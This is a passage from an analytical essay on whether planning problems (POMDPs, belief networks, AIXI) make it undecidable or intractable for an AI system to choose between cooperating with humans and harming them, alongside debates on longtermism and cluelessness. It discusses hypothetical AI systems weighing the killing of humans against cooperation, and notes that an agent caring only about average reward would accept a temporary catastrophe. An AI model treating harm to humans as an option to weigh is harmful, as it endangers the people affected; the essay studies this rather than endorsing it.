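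Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 229 more steps. The system has to look further ahead when γ is closer to 1. With γ at 0.999999, the same error of 0.01 requires about 18 million steps. The number of steps is always finite, and so is the number of plans to compare, but comparing them all may take far too long. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes looking ahead a finite number of steps as a standard way to solve POMDPs with no fixed end.

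Boutilier and colleagues write that even approximately maximising discounted reward over an infinite future is undecidable. They cite Madani and colleagues, who say that their results extend to "corresponding approximation problems". Lusena and colleagues, however, write that exact algorithms for an infinite future may run forever, but that one can check when the policy is within a chosen distance of the best and stop them then.

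The answer depends on what counts as approximate. An algorithm can use the cut-off to compute the best value to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, but computing it to within a fixed percentage can be undecidable when some rewards are negative. In the stopping game, the best value is either 0 or a positive number that may be very small. An estimate within 1 per cent of 0 must be exactly 0, so an algorithm that always gave such estimates could determine whether a winning string exists. Boutilier and colleagues' statement is therefore too strong for the question that matters here, which is how much value the system would lose by choosing wrongly.

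The cut-off also shows why the problem is undecidable. Suppose the system keeps extending its calculation until one option is ahead by more than everything still to come could offset. This procedure eventually stops with the right answer unless the two options are exactly equal in value, in which case it runs forever. While the calculation is running, the system cannot always tell whether the options are tied or differ very slightly.

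Small differences can take a very long time to find. If γ is 0.99 and the shortest winning string in the stopping game has 10,000 letters, playing the game is worth at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A system that stopped searching long before it found the string, and never played, would lose almost nothing.

When cooperating with humans and harming them are nearly tied, a system that picks the worse option loses almost nothing by its own standard. The difference may still be very large for the humans, whose survival could depend on 0.01 in the system's total. Near-ties are harmless only if the system's values are the only ones at stake, or if those values include enough concern for humans that killing everyone could not nearly tie with cooperating.

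### When patience has no limit

Boutilier and colleagues write that discounting suits economic problems and systems that might end at any moment, but is hard to justify for many realistic AI tasks. Many longtermists also reject discounting human welfare, because they think suffering in a thousand years matters as much as suffering today. Without discounting, the rewards after the cut-off may be worth as much as those before it, or more.

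Over an unlimited future, even rough estimates can be uncomputable. Fijalkow proves that no algorithm can take any probabilistic automaton and output "yes" if some strings bring the chance of success as close to 1 as we like, and "no" if no string brings it above 1/2. This holds even if the algorithm is allowed to do anything in the cases between. An agent therefore has no general method for telling whether its prospects are excellent or no better than a coin toss.

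The proof turns a tiny advantage into near-certainty. It starts with a trial that succeeds with probability x. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, where it faces n trials in a row. On the left, it passes each trial with probability x, and if it passes all n, it wins for good. On the right, it passes each trial with probability 1 − x, and if it passes all n, it loses for good. If it fails any trial on either side, it returns to the coin toss.

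If x is 1/2 or less, the agent's chance of winning is never better than even. If x is slightly more than 1/2, the left side becomes much more likely to finish than the right as n grows, so with enough rounds the agent is almost certain to win. With x at 0.51 and n at 100, it wins about 98 per cent of the time. Fijalkow applies this to a hard question by replacing the trial with an automaton, so that x is the chance that the automaton accepts a string the agent chooses. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes x greater than 1/2, so no algorithm can always tell whether the agent can be almost certain to win or has at best an even chance.

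With x at 0.51, an agent using this method needs more than 10²⁹ rounds on average before it wins or loses. Any discounting that matters over that many rounds makes the eventual prize almost worthless, which is why cutting off the future works for an agent that discounts but fails for one that doesn't.

Another way to deal with an endless future is to use average reward, the limit of the total reward over n steps divided by n as n grows. Lusena and colleagues show that no algorithm can approximate the best average for every POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. They use a construction by Madani and colleagues that turns any program into such a POMDP. If the program halts, one policy has an average close to 1 and all others have averages close to 0. If it never halts, every policy has an average close to 0. Even a crude estimate of the best average would therefore show whether the program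 halts.

The average reward over an unlimited future is an odd standard for judging a choice between cooperating and harming, because anything temporary does not affect it. A catastrophe that lasted a billion years and was then repaired would leave the average unchanged, so an agent that cared only about its average reward would have no objection to causing one.

### If the unstable period is short

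A reader of the longtermism critic's essay objected that many longtermists don't have an endless planning problem in mind. They think we live in a brief period of instability, after which the world will settle into some lasting state. Choosing well would then be no harder than planning up to that point.

The critic accepted this for cases in which the end comes regardless of what we do and we can see when it has come, such as a known asteroid on course for Earth. But the critic replied that work on AI alignment continues until alignment is achieved, so its end depends on what we do. Even if we expect the work to take ten years, the problem has no built-in deadline. Planning for ten years and then estimating how good the final situation is would only move the difficulty into the estimate, because we would have to tell a safe world from one with a hidden danger. The critic cited Rice's theorem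 to argue that no general method can do this.

The calculation does not need a deadline, though the critic is right that an expected length does not provide one. Suppose that, whatever the system does, the world has at least a 10 per cent chance of settling each year. The chance that it is still unsettled after 100 years is then at most about 1 in 38,000. If the system knows the values of the possible final states, it loses very little by ignoring everything after that, and it can plan further ahead if it wants more accuracy. The cut-off fails when the agent can keep the outcome open for as long as it likes without penalty, as in the game of left and right. Whether the premise applies to alignment therefore depends on whether anyone could put off the outcome indefinitely, an empirical question that theorems about POMDPs cannot resolve.

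To compute an expected value, an agent needs the probability that the final state is safe, which the POMDP supplies. The agent does not have to verify that the state is safe, so the point about hidden dangers does not apply to this computation. Finding trustworthy probabilities for the real world may be very hard, but that is a different problem.

### Worlds that reveal their state

Since undecidability depends on how little the agent can see, some researchers study problems where it can see enough. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the agent, whatever it does, will almost certainly be able to work out the exact state of the world infinitely often, though it may not know it in between. An example is a machine that occasionally resets itself and shows a light when it does. The paper also studies a stricter version, and gives exact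 algorithms for important goals in both.

Their algorithms ignore the probabilities and keep only a list of the states the world might be in. A world with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such lists, so the problem is finite. In general this shortcut gives wrong answers, because an agent that never learns the state may slowly accumulate risks that the lists do not show. Regularly revealing the state keeps those risks from accumulating forever.

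An agent may have to wait a long time for a revelation. Belly and colleagues describe a world with n + 2 states in which no revelation can occur for the first 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a billion steps for 32 states. Even with revelations, some goals remain undecidable.

These results concern goals that an agent can achieve with probability 1, such as returning to a safe state again and again. A system could in principle use them to determine whether it has a policy that is certain to meet such a goal after cooperating. But premise 2 is about whether cooperating has a higher expected value than harming, which the system cannot determine from these results.

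### AIXI and worlds the agent does not know

All these theorems assume that the agent knows how its world works. AIXI, the mathematical model of a perfect agent, starts without that knowledge. It has to consider every program that might be producing its observations, and some of these programs run forever without producing the next observation. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so AIXI cannot be computed.

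In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if an algorithm can keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right answer, although we may never know when it has settled. Whether a program halts is limit computable, because an algorithm can run the program, guess "no", and change its guess to "yes" if the program stops. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable. But they also described a limit computable version, even for an infinite future, if we accept actions whose value is within a small margin of the best.

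Accepting a nearly optimal action instead of an exact optimum also helps AIXI, but less than it helps an agent that knows its world. If an agent discounts the future and its world is known and computable, it can calculate a nearly optimal action and then take it. The relaxed version of AIXI can only keep revising its guess, and it cannot tell when it is safe to stop. This is because it must consider every possible program, so the problem would remain even if its future were short.

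### Whether a real choice has an infinite horizon

Researchers often use an infinite horizon for tasks that have no fixed end. Boutilier and colleagues' example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Nobody expects it to do this forever, but its last day is unknown, and a plan that stopped at an arbitrary date would make it behave strangely as that date approached.

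Uncertainty about when rewards will end can justify discounting. If everything the system cares about has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, a reward n steps away has a 0.99ⁿ chance of arriving. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, so the system can use the cut-off even if it cares about all times equally. If its rewards can continue only up to some fixed limit, even 10¹⁰⁰ steps, there are finitely many plans to compare and the question is decidable.

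If a system assigns some probability to a future with no end and adds up rewards without discounting, both options may have an infinite expected total. In that case, more computation won't show which option is better, and the system needs a different standard for comparing them.

The theorems also let the agent use plans of any complexity, but a real system has limited memory. Lusena and colleagues model an agent that chooses its action, and what to store, from its latest observation and the current contents of its memory. A given amount of memory allows only finitely many such policies, and an algorithm can compute the discounted or average value of each. The best policy that fits in the system's memory is therefore computable, even over an endless future. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports a similar result for deciding whether an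 agent can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Fijalkow's theorem shows that this is undecidable for unrestricted policies, but with small memories it is NP-complete and therefore decidable.

The undecidability results therefore apply to a real choice only under fairly unusual conditions. The agent must see only part of its world and have an unlimited future and unlimited memory. It must also either need to distinguish exact ties from tiny differences or give full weight to rewards however late they come. Most real choices fail at least one of these conditions, but they can still be hard. An agent with two actions, two possible observations and ten bits of memory has more than 10⁶⁷⁸¹ policies to choose from.

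## Answers that exist but cost too much to compute

A planning problem with finitely many plans is decidable, and it is easier to solve than the number of plans suggests. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has about 10³⁰⁸ plans for its next ten steps, because each plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. These plans overlap heavily, so a search through the possible histories of actions and observations finds the best plan with about a million evaluations.

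### Searching every history

A history is the list of what the agent has done and observed so far. Each step adds one of two actions and one of two observations, so there are 4ᴴ histories of H steps. The search starts with the histories that are one step short of the end. For each one, it computes the expected reward of each action and keeps the better action. It then moves back a step, averages over the observations that could follow each action, and again keeps the better action. When it reaches the present, it has the value of each option.

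Looking 200 steps ahead in this way takes about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ evaluations. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 needs to look 917 steps ahead for an error of 0.01, which would take about 10⁵⁵² evaluations. A machine a million times faster could look only ten steps further ahead.

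These figures measure how much computation one method needs, and a cleverer method might need far less. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied the problem itself and proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, provided the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in PSPACE. Such an algorithm would also prove that P = NP, so few specialists expect to find one.

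Planning is much easier when the agent can see the state of the world. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) gives the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. With one action left, the best chance of a castle is 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without. With two actions left and no moat, digging first gives a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Trying to build twice gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, so the builder should skip the moat. Each further step requires one short calculation for each state, and the builder never has to consider the different sequences of events that could have led to that state.

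That method requires a list of all the states, which may be too long to write out. Two yes-or-no facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, give four states, and each additional fact doubles the number. Three hundred facts give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Planning is hard even for an agent that sees everything if the input is a list of facts with rules for how they change. Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a given probability is then EXP-complete. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest problems are proven not to be in P, so no efficient algorithm can solve every planning problem of this kind, even if P = NP. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if a plan can take no more actions than a fixed power of the length of the description.

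### Cheaper ways to compare two options

A system can estimate how good a plan is by simulating it many times and averaging the results. If it measures value on a scale from 0 to 1, about 50,000 simulations leave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.01. The number of simulations needed doesn't depend on how many states the world has. Comparing two plans over 200 steps would take about 20 million simulated steps, which is far fewer than 10¹²⁰.

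Exact questions about the same plans can still be intractable. Littman and colleagues prove that, with the compact kind of description, it is PP-complete to decide whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with more than a given probability. PP is the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a quick random procedure outputs "yes" more than half the time, and it contains all of NP. Sampling doesn't solve these problems, because the chance of success may exceed 0.5 by too little for any practical number of samples to detect.

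Sampling also evaluates only the plans the system has found, while the value of an option depends on the best plan that could follow it. But the system may not need the best plan to choose correctly. In the earlier example with reliable and unreliable humans, harming them was worth exactly 6. If the system finds one plan for cooperating that is worth about 7.7, cooperating is better whatever other plans exist. To establish that harming is better, the system has to show that every plan for cooperating is worth less than 6, which may take much longer. The difficulty is reversed if the value of cooperating is known instead.

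Many problems also have structure that lets a search merge histories. If the humans never change, the order of the system's observations doesn't affect its beliefs about them, so it needs only a tally of how often each observation followed each action. There are about 1.4 million possible tallies after 200 steps, and about 70 million across all the steps, which an ordinary computer can evaluate. The theorems imply that some problems have no shortcut like this unless P = PSPACE, but they don't establish whether a particular choice between cooperating and harming is one of those problems.

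### An argument from belief networks

So far the system has had the probabilities it needs for each step. It may also have to work out the probability of a distant event from many smaller ones, and in 2022 another critic of longtermism argued that this can be too hard. The argument has three premises:

1. If an event might occur, then some loss is large enough that, if the event would cause it, we ought to take costly steps now to prevent the event or soften its effects.
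2. If an event will not occur, no loss is large enough to justify such steps. Venus colliding with Earth tomorrow would be terrible, but it isn't going to happen, so we shouldn't pay to prevent it.
3. There may be no efficient algorithm that takes any theory of how events are related, and any very harmful event, and correctly outputs whether the event could occur according to the theory.

The critic concludes that there may be no efficient algorithm for deciding which harms we ought to prevent, and that longtermism may therefore fail to guide action. The second conclusion also assumes that a principle guides action only if we can efficiently work out what it recommends in every case.

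Premise 3 comes from Gregory Cooper's 1990 theorem about belief networks. A belief network is a set of statements, each true or false, joined by arrows. Each statement has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of truth values of the statements with arrows pointing to it. Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given statement has a probability above zero.

One can see why by building a network out of a problem called 3-SAT. This problem gives you some switches and a list of conditions, each of which names up to three switch positions and requires at least one of them. Can you set the switches so as to meet every condition at once? 3-SAT is NP-hard, and it turns into a belief network as follows:

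1. Make each switch a statement that is true or false with equal probability, like a coin toss.
2. Make each condition a statement that is true exactly when the switches meet it.
3. Add a statement called "disaster" that is true exactly when all the conditions are. (A chain of intermediate statements keeps the tables small.)

With n switches, the probability of disaster is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero exactly when the conditions have a solution, so an efficient test for whether it is above zero would solve 3-SAT efficiently.

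In this network, a disaster can be possible but extremely unlikely. With 100 switches and one solution, its probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An agent that maximises expected value would spend money to prevent it only if the loss were more than 10³⁰ times the cost. The theorem is a problem for longtermists because premise 1 allows losses of any size, so no probability is too small to matter.

### Ignoring small probabilities

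A natural response is to assume limits on the harms and costs. If the harm from a disaster is never more than a million times the minimum cost of preventing it, we can ignore any disaster with a probability below one in a million. We then only need to know whether a disaster's probability is above some threshold ε. The critic replied that deciding this is still NP-hard for any ε between 0 and 1/2, and offered a proof.

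The proof has a mistake. It tries to show that a quick threshold test would also solve a different hard problem, that of deciding whether any complete assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements has more than a given probability. Its first step is that either the event or its opposite has a probability above ε. When ε is below 1/2, this is true of every event, so running the test gives no information. The proof then infers that some complete assignment has a probability above εⁿ⁻¹, where n is now the number of statements in the network. This is also always true in large networks. The 2ⁿ assignments have a total probability of 1, so the most likely one has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, which is more than εⁿ⁻¹ once n is large enough. With that threshold, the problem isn't hard for large networks, because the answer is always "yes".

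The conclusion is still correct, and adding one coin to the 3-SAT network proves it. The coin lands heads with probability ε, and a catastrophe happens if the coin lands heads or the disaster occurs. The probability of catastrophe is ε + (1 − ε) × P(disaster), which is above ε if and only if the conditions have a solution. Littman and colleagues' theorem about fixed plans also supports the conclusion. Testing whether a plan's chance of success is above a threshold is nearly the same problem, and it is PP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

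This proof also shows that the hard cases matter little to someone who has accepted a threshold. With 100 switches and one solution, the probability of catastrophe exceeds ε by less than 10⁻³⁰. If the threshold marks the point where preventing the catastrophe is exactly as good as not preventing it, the two options are again nearly tied, and the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one.

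### Estimates with and without evidence

Simulation efficiently estimates a statement's probability in any belief network, as long as we have not observed anything. We repeatedly toss the coins, fill in the other statements from their tables, and count how often the one we care about comes out true. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that no efficient method can always give good estimates once we take observations into account, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

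Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the disaster in the 3-SAT network occurs, and also sounds by mistake with probability 4⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of switches. If the conditions have no solution, every alarm is false. If they have a solution, the disaster has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, far higher than that of a false alarm. With seven or more switches, the disaster is then over 99 per cent likely given an alarm. Even a very rough estimate of the disaster's probability given an alarm would therefore distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT.

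Simulation fails here because it has to discard every run in which the alarm stays silent, which is nearly all of them. In 1997 Dagum and Luby described an efficient method for networks with only a few observations and no extreme conditional probabilities (ones arbitrarily close to 0 or 1). The critic objected that longtermists could use it only by assuming that every combination of events has some chance of happening. They would then need limits on harms and costs to avoid spending huge sums on tiny probabilities.

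The critic also pointed out that precise estimates can take a long time to compute even when sampling works. The number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the allowed error. If getting within 0.05 of the true value takes one minute, getting within 0.025 takes four minutes and getting within 0.0001 takes about 174 days.

That is a long time for one computer, but the samples are independent, so 250,000 computers could do the work in a minute. A powerful system might well have that many. It may also not need that much precision. In the earlier example, cooperating was worth 90 and harming 75 on a scale up to 150, a difference of a tenth of the scale. Two estimates with errors below 0.05 of the scale are enough to rank the options, and each takes a minute.

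Rare events are a more serious problem. An estimate with an error of 0.0001 is useless for an event with a probability of one in a million, and it takes a million simulated futures on average to see such an event once. A system can do better by simulating the dangerous routes more often than they would occur and then scaling down the result, but it has to know which routes are dangerous. If the case for harming or cooperating depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, sampling may not settle the question.

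### Objections to the argument

Longtermists do not need an algorithm that works for every network, because they want to know about a few events, such as nuclear war or extinction caused by AI, and a special method for those would be enough. The critic answered that quick methods exist for events in sparse parts of a network, where statements have few connections, but that the severity of an event is no reason to expect it to be in a sparse part. This is true, but severity is also no reason to expect the event to be in a hard part. To show that a real forecast is intractable, the critic would have to describe the network behind it.

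A related objection is that we only need networks that good science supports. The critic agreed that climate models and the record of nuclear weapons give us usable probabilities, but said that we have no comparable models of catastrophe from AI. The critic may be right, but the problem would then be a lack of evidence, which a faster algorithm would not supply.

One commenter argued that the theorem has no bearing on what forecasters do, because nobody bases a forecast on a model whose probabilities they can't compute. The models in use must therefore be tractable, and should be judged by how well they predict. The critic replied that people may be drawing on models that are intractable in general. For example, a tennis player seems to predict the results of a return almost perfectly without solving the general problem. The critic added that when people say an event has a positive probability,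 they may be contradicting their other beliefs.

The tennis player example supports the commenter more than the critic. If people can make good predictions with a model that is hard to compute in general, that hardness is a poor reason to distrust a particular prediction. The worry about inconsistent beliefs is more persuasive, because checking a large set of beliefs for consistency is itself hard, and a forecaster could fail at it without noticing.

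Another commenter asked why we can't give every event some probability and focus on the likelier ones. The commenter argued that longtermists care about broad classes of outcomes, such as whether AI has caused human extinction by 2100, and that it would be absurd to give either answer a probability of zero. The critic replied that even a broad class can have zero probability, as when a fair coin tossed forever lands heads only finitely many times. The critic added that we understand how votes decide an election but don't understand advanced AI in that way. The commenter agreed that we understand AI much less well, but thought we knew enough to assign a positive and probably substantial probability.

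The commenter has the stronger argument. The coin example shows that some broad classes of events can have zero probability, but nobody has offered a reason to think that extinction from AI is one of them. The critic acknowledged that longtermists' best option was to give every event a positive probability, bound the size of harms and costs, and hope that simulations would be accurate enough. For an agent that reasons this way, NP-hardness is no longer an objection in principle, and the remaining problem is how much computation the estimates require.

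### Complexity theory in December 2026

The critic's conclusion depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which 117 AI agents were working on the problem in late November. Three theorems rule out families of possible proofs. *AI #197* (thezvi) reports that in early December US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid change to new forms of encryption after unexplained advances in code-breaking. Even an efficient attack on RSA, a widely used cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, would not show that P = NP, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

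A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that no efficient algorithm can handle every belief network. A proof that P = NP would undermine premise 3. By a known theorem about approximate counting, it would also mean that good estimates can be computed efficiently even after observations, though exact comparisons with a threshold might still be intractable. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, adds that a proof that P = NP might not yield a shortcut fast enough to use.

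Two other results from the autumn of 2026 bear on the argument. The first concerns exact probabilities. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The more familiar determinant is ad − bc, and there is an efficient way to calculate it for tables of any size. The proofs show that calculating the permanent requires a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

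Permanents appear in questions about probability. Suppose two workers each take or leave each of two jobs, independently and with known probabilities. The chance that each worker takes exactly one job and each job goes to exactly one worker is a simple factor times the permanent of the table of odds, where an event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). The same holds for any number of workers and jobs, and a belief network can represent the problem. So no efficient method that uses only arithmetic on the given probabilities can calculate exact answers in every belief network, whether or not P = NP.

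The theorem covers only methods limited to arithmetic, and the minimum it sets is low. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is some positive constant. If c were 1, the minimum for a table with 1,000 rows would be only about 500,000 operations, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ, or 10³⁰¹. The theorem also does not cover approximation. An efficient randomised algorithm by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda (2004) estimates the permanent of any table without negative numbers to within any chosen percentage, so it works on tables of odds.

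The second result makes 3-SAT easier than most specialists had believed. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions exactly in subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential. Anthropic published its own disproof hours later, and both companies' models had found their results on 16 October.

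Computer checks in the proof language Lean support both papers. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the checked version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm takes more than polynomial time, so it does not show that P = NP.

An agent can calculate the probability of disaster in the network by counting the solutions and dividing by 2ⁿ. The networks used to prove Cooper's theorem are therefore easier to solve than they seemed, though still intractable if P ≠ NP. Some claims about other networks now need different proofs. For example, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag used the hypothesis in 2010 to argue that exact calculation is efficient only in networks shaped roughly like trees.

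None of this gives a planner a faster program today. Tamindir notes that both algorithms are purely theoretical and that Anthropic's paper disclaims any consequence for solving such problems in practice. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the result could allow much more efficient computing in many areas. The argument about cooperating and harming therefore should not assume that the best method known today is the best possible. The same doubt applies to the figure of 10¹²⁰, although the new algorithms are for 3-SAT and nobody has shown that they speed up planning when only part of the world can be observed.

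## Missing evidence, missing computation and what can still be predicted

A faster algorithm helps an agent only if computation is what it lacks. A system may fail to know whether cooperating or harming is better for three different reasons:

- *Missing evidence.* Humans may or may not keep their side of a bargain, and nothing the system has observed settles the matter. Calculating for longer won't help, but watching them might.
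- *Missing computation.* Humans have promised the system a large reward for cooperating if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The system knows the definition of pi, which fixes the digit, but no known method could reach it.
- *Unawareness.* The system compares its options by the energy and security each would bring. It never considers that another civilisation might one day refuse to deal with a machine that had destroyed its makers.

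Premise 2 is about missing computation, but an agent with unlimited computation could still lack evidence or overlook a possibility. Most philosophical work on long-run consequences is about those two problems.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, in 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Killing or saving someone changes who is born later, and those people's actions change who is born after them, so the effects may keep spreading for as long as there are people. If so, the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

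One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out on average, since the woman could just as easily have been the ancestor of someone who prevented a war. Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. He adds that even if it does, the foreseeable effects give us only a very weak reason to act when so much else is at stake. But a weak reason is enough for an agent that maximises expected value, provided the unforeseeable effects do cancel out on average.

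In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for some choices. Helping an old lady across the road may delay a few drivers and so change which children they later conceive. But any distant result that might follow from helping her is just as likely to follow from not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it gives us no reason to change our minds about helping.

Complex cluelessness is more troublesome. It arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be better, other reasons to think that those of the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is donating money for bed nets that protect people from malaria. The nets save lives, which may change the size of the population, and there are arguments both that a larger population would be good for the future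 and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

A system choosing between cooperating with humans and harming them would probably face the complex kind. Humans might invent things it needs, or they might build a rival to it. More computation would help it work out what its evidence implies about each possibility, but the evidence might still not show whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

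### How quickly influence fades

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) estimates how much the unpredictability of the far future matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately uses pessimistic numbers for the second, assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise our chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

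The benefit lasts only until some later event cancels it. A catastrophe might destroy humanity after all, or, if we had died out, another civilisation might have taken our place. After either event, it no longer matters whether we survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is therefore

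EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in our chance of survival, v(t) is the yearly value of a surviving civilisation, and t starts a thousand years from now.

If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, reducing the risk of extinction beats the health programmes only if r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event every 83 million years. If we spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars we reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Reducing the risk of extinction then beats the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Near that threshold, the benefit of reducing the risk is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so it grows about 10,000 times larger if the events become ten times rarer.

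The factor e^(−rt) works like a discount factor. With one cancelling event every 7,400 years, 99 per cent of the expected benefit comes within about 74,000 years.

Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours preventing extinction. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that we settle other stars and, if we do, a one in a thousand chance that r is a millionth or less. Those possibilities alone make preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. But nearly all that value comes from very unlikely outcomes, and Tarsney worries that the case may depend on probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁸. The argument is therefore unlikely to convince people who distrust expected value when tiny probabilities decide the answer.

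Tarsney's model shows how quickly our influence fades, but it assumes we know that our money makes survival more likely. Someone with complex cluelessness does not know this. If p might be negative, the factor e^(−rt) shrinks the possible harm and the possible benefit equally, so we still can't tell which is larger.

A more powerful system might be much less clueless than we are. Tarsney points out that someone who knew the exact chances of every consequence could have enormous influence even with otherwise ordinary human abilities. They could write a book of instructions for important people, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade the readers to follow it.

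### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Tarsney's calculation requires a list of possible futures. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that our lists are too crude for this. They leave out many possibilities, and those they include are often vague. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe.

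To calculate an expected value, we would have to say how likely each of these futures is. One probability distribution might give the paperclips a probability of 0.8 and the other future 0.2, while another reverses the numbers. DiGiovanni argues that we often have no good reason to prefer one distribution to the other, so we should keep both, along with every other distribution that our evidence allows. One act is then better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. If each act has the higher expected value under some of the distributions, we cannot compare the two acts.

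DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for its total consequences, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is crude enough, we have no basis for such an expectation.
3. Our understanding of any two acts is in fact that crude.

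DiGiovanni concludes that total consequences never give us a justified preference. The argument is about people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, anywhere and at any time, but it would also apply to an AI system with equally far-reaching goals. Premise 3 of the argument about cooperating and harming is that an agent in this position has no justified choice, and DiGiovanni's argument supports that premise better than any theorem about computation does. DiGiovanni does not think every choice is therefore arbitrary, since we may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

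DiGiovanni argues that even if the possibilities we haven't thought of seemed to cancel out, they would not stay balanced, because discovering one should change what we expect of the rest. We also don't find possibilities at random. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons for acting, while cautious people may more easily think of dangers, and we don't know which bias is stronger.

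In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathered replies to the argument. Elliott Thornley won first prize among 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Thornley's is the best reply to the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it, because Thornley accepts the rule that one act must win under every distribution and shows that some acts do.

Suppose the system has two distributions that it cannot choose between. Cooperating is worth 100 under the first and 0 under the second, and harming is worth 0 under the first and 100 under the second. Doing nothing is worth 40 under both. Tossing a coin to decide between cooperating and harming is worth 50 under both, so the system has a justified preference for the coin toss over doing nothing. In general, under standard assumptions, if an option is not the best under any distribution, some random mixture of the others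 is better under all of them.

Thornley proposes ruling out such options and choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution. One of the judges objected that this is very thin support, because the chosen option may look terrible under another distribution. In the example, cooperating and harming both pass Thornley's test, so although the reply refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, it doesn't help an agent choose between them.

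West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that much of what looks like unawareness is missing computation. Suppose you know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chicken involves more days of suffering on factory farms per calorie than beef. You may support a campaign against beef until somebody points out that these two facts count against it. You have then learned what follows from facts you already knew, rather than a new fact about the world.

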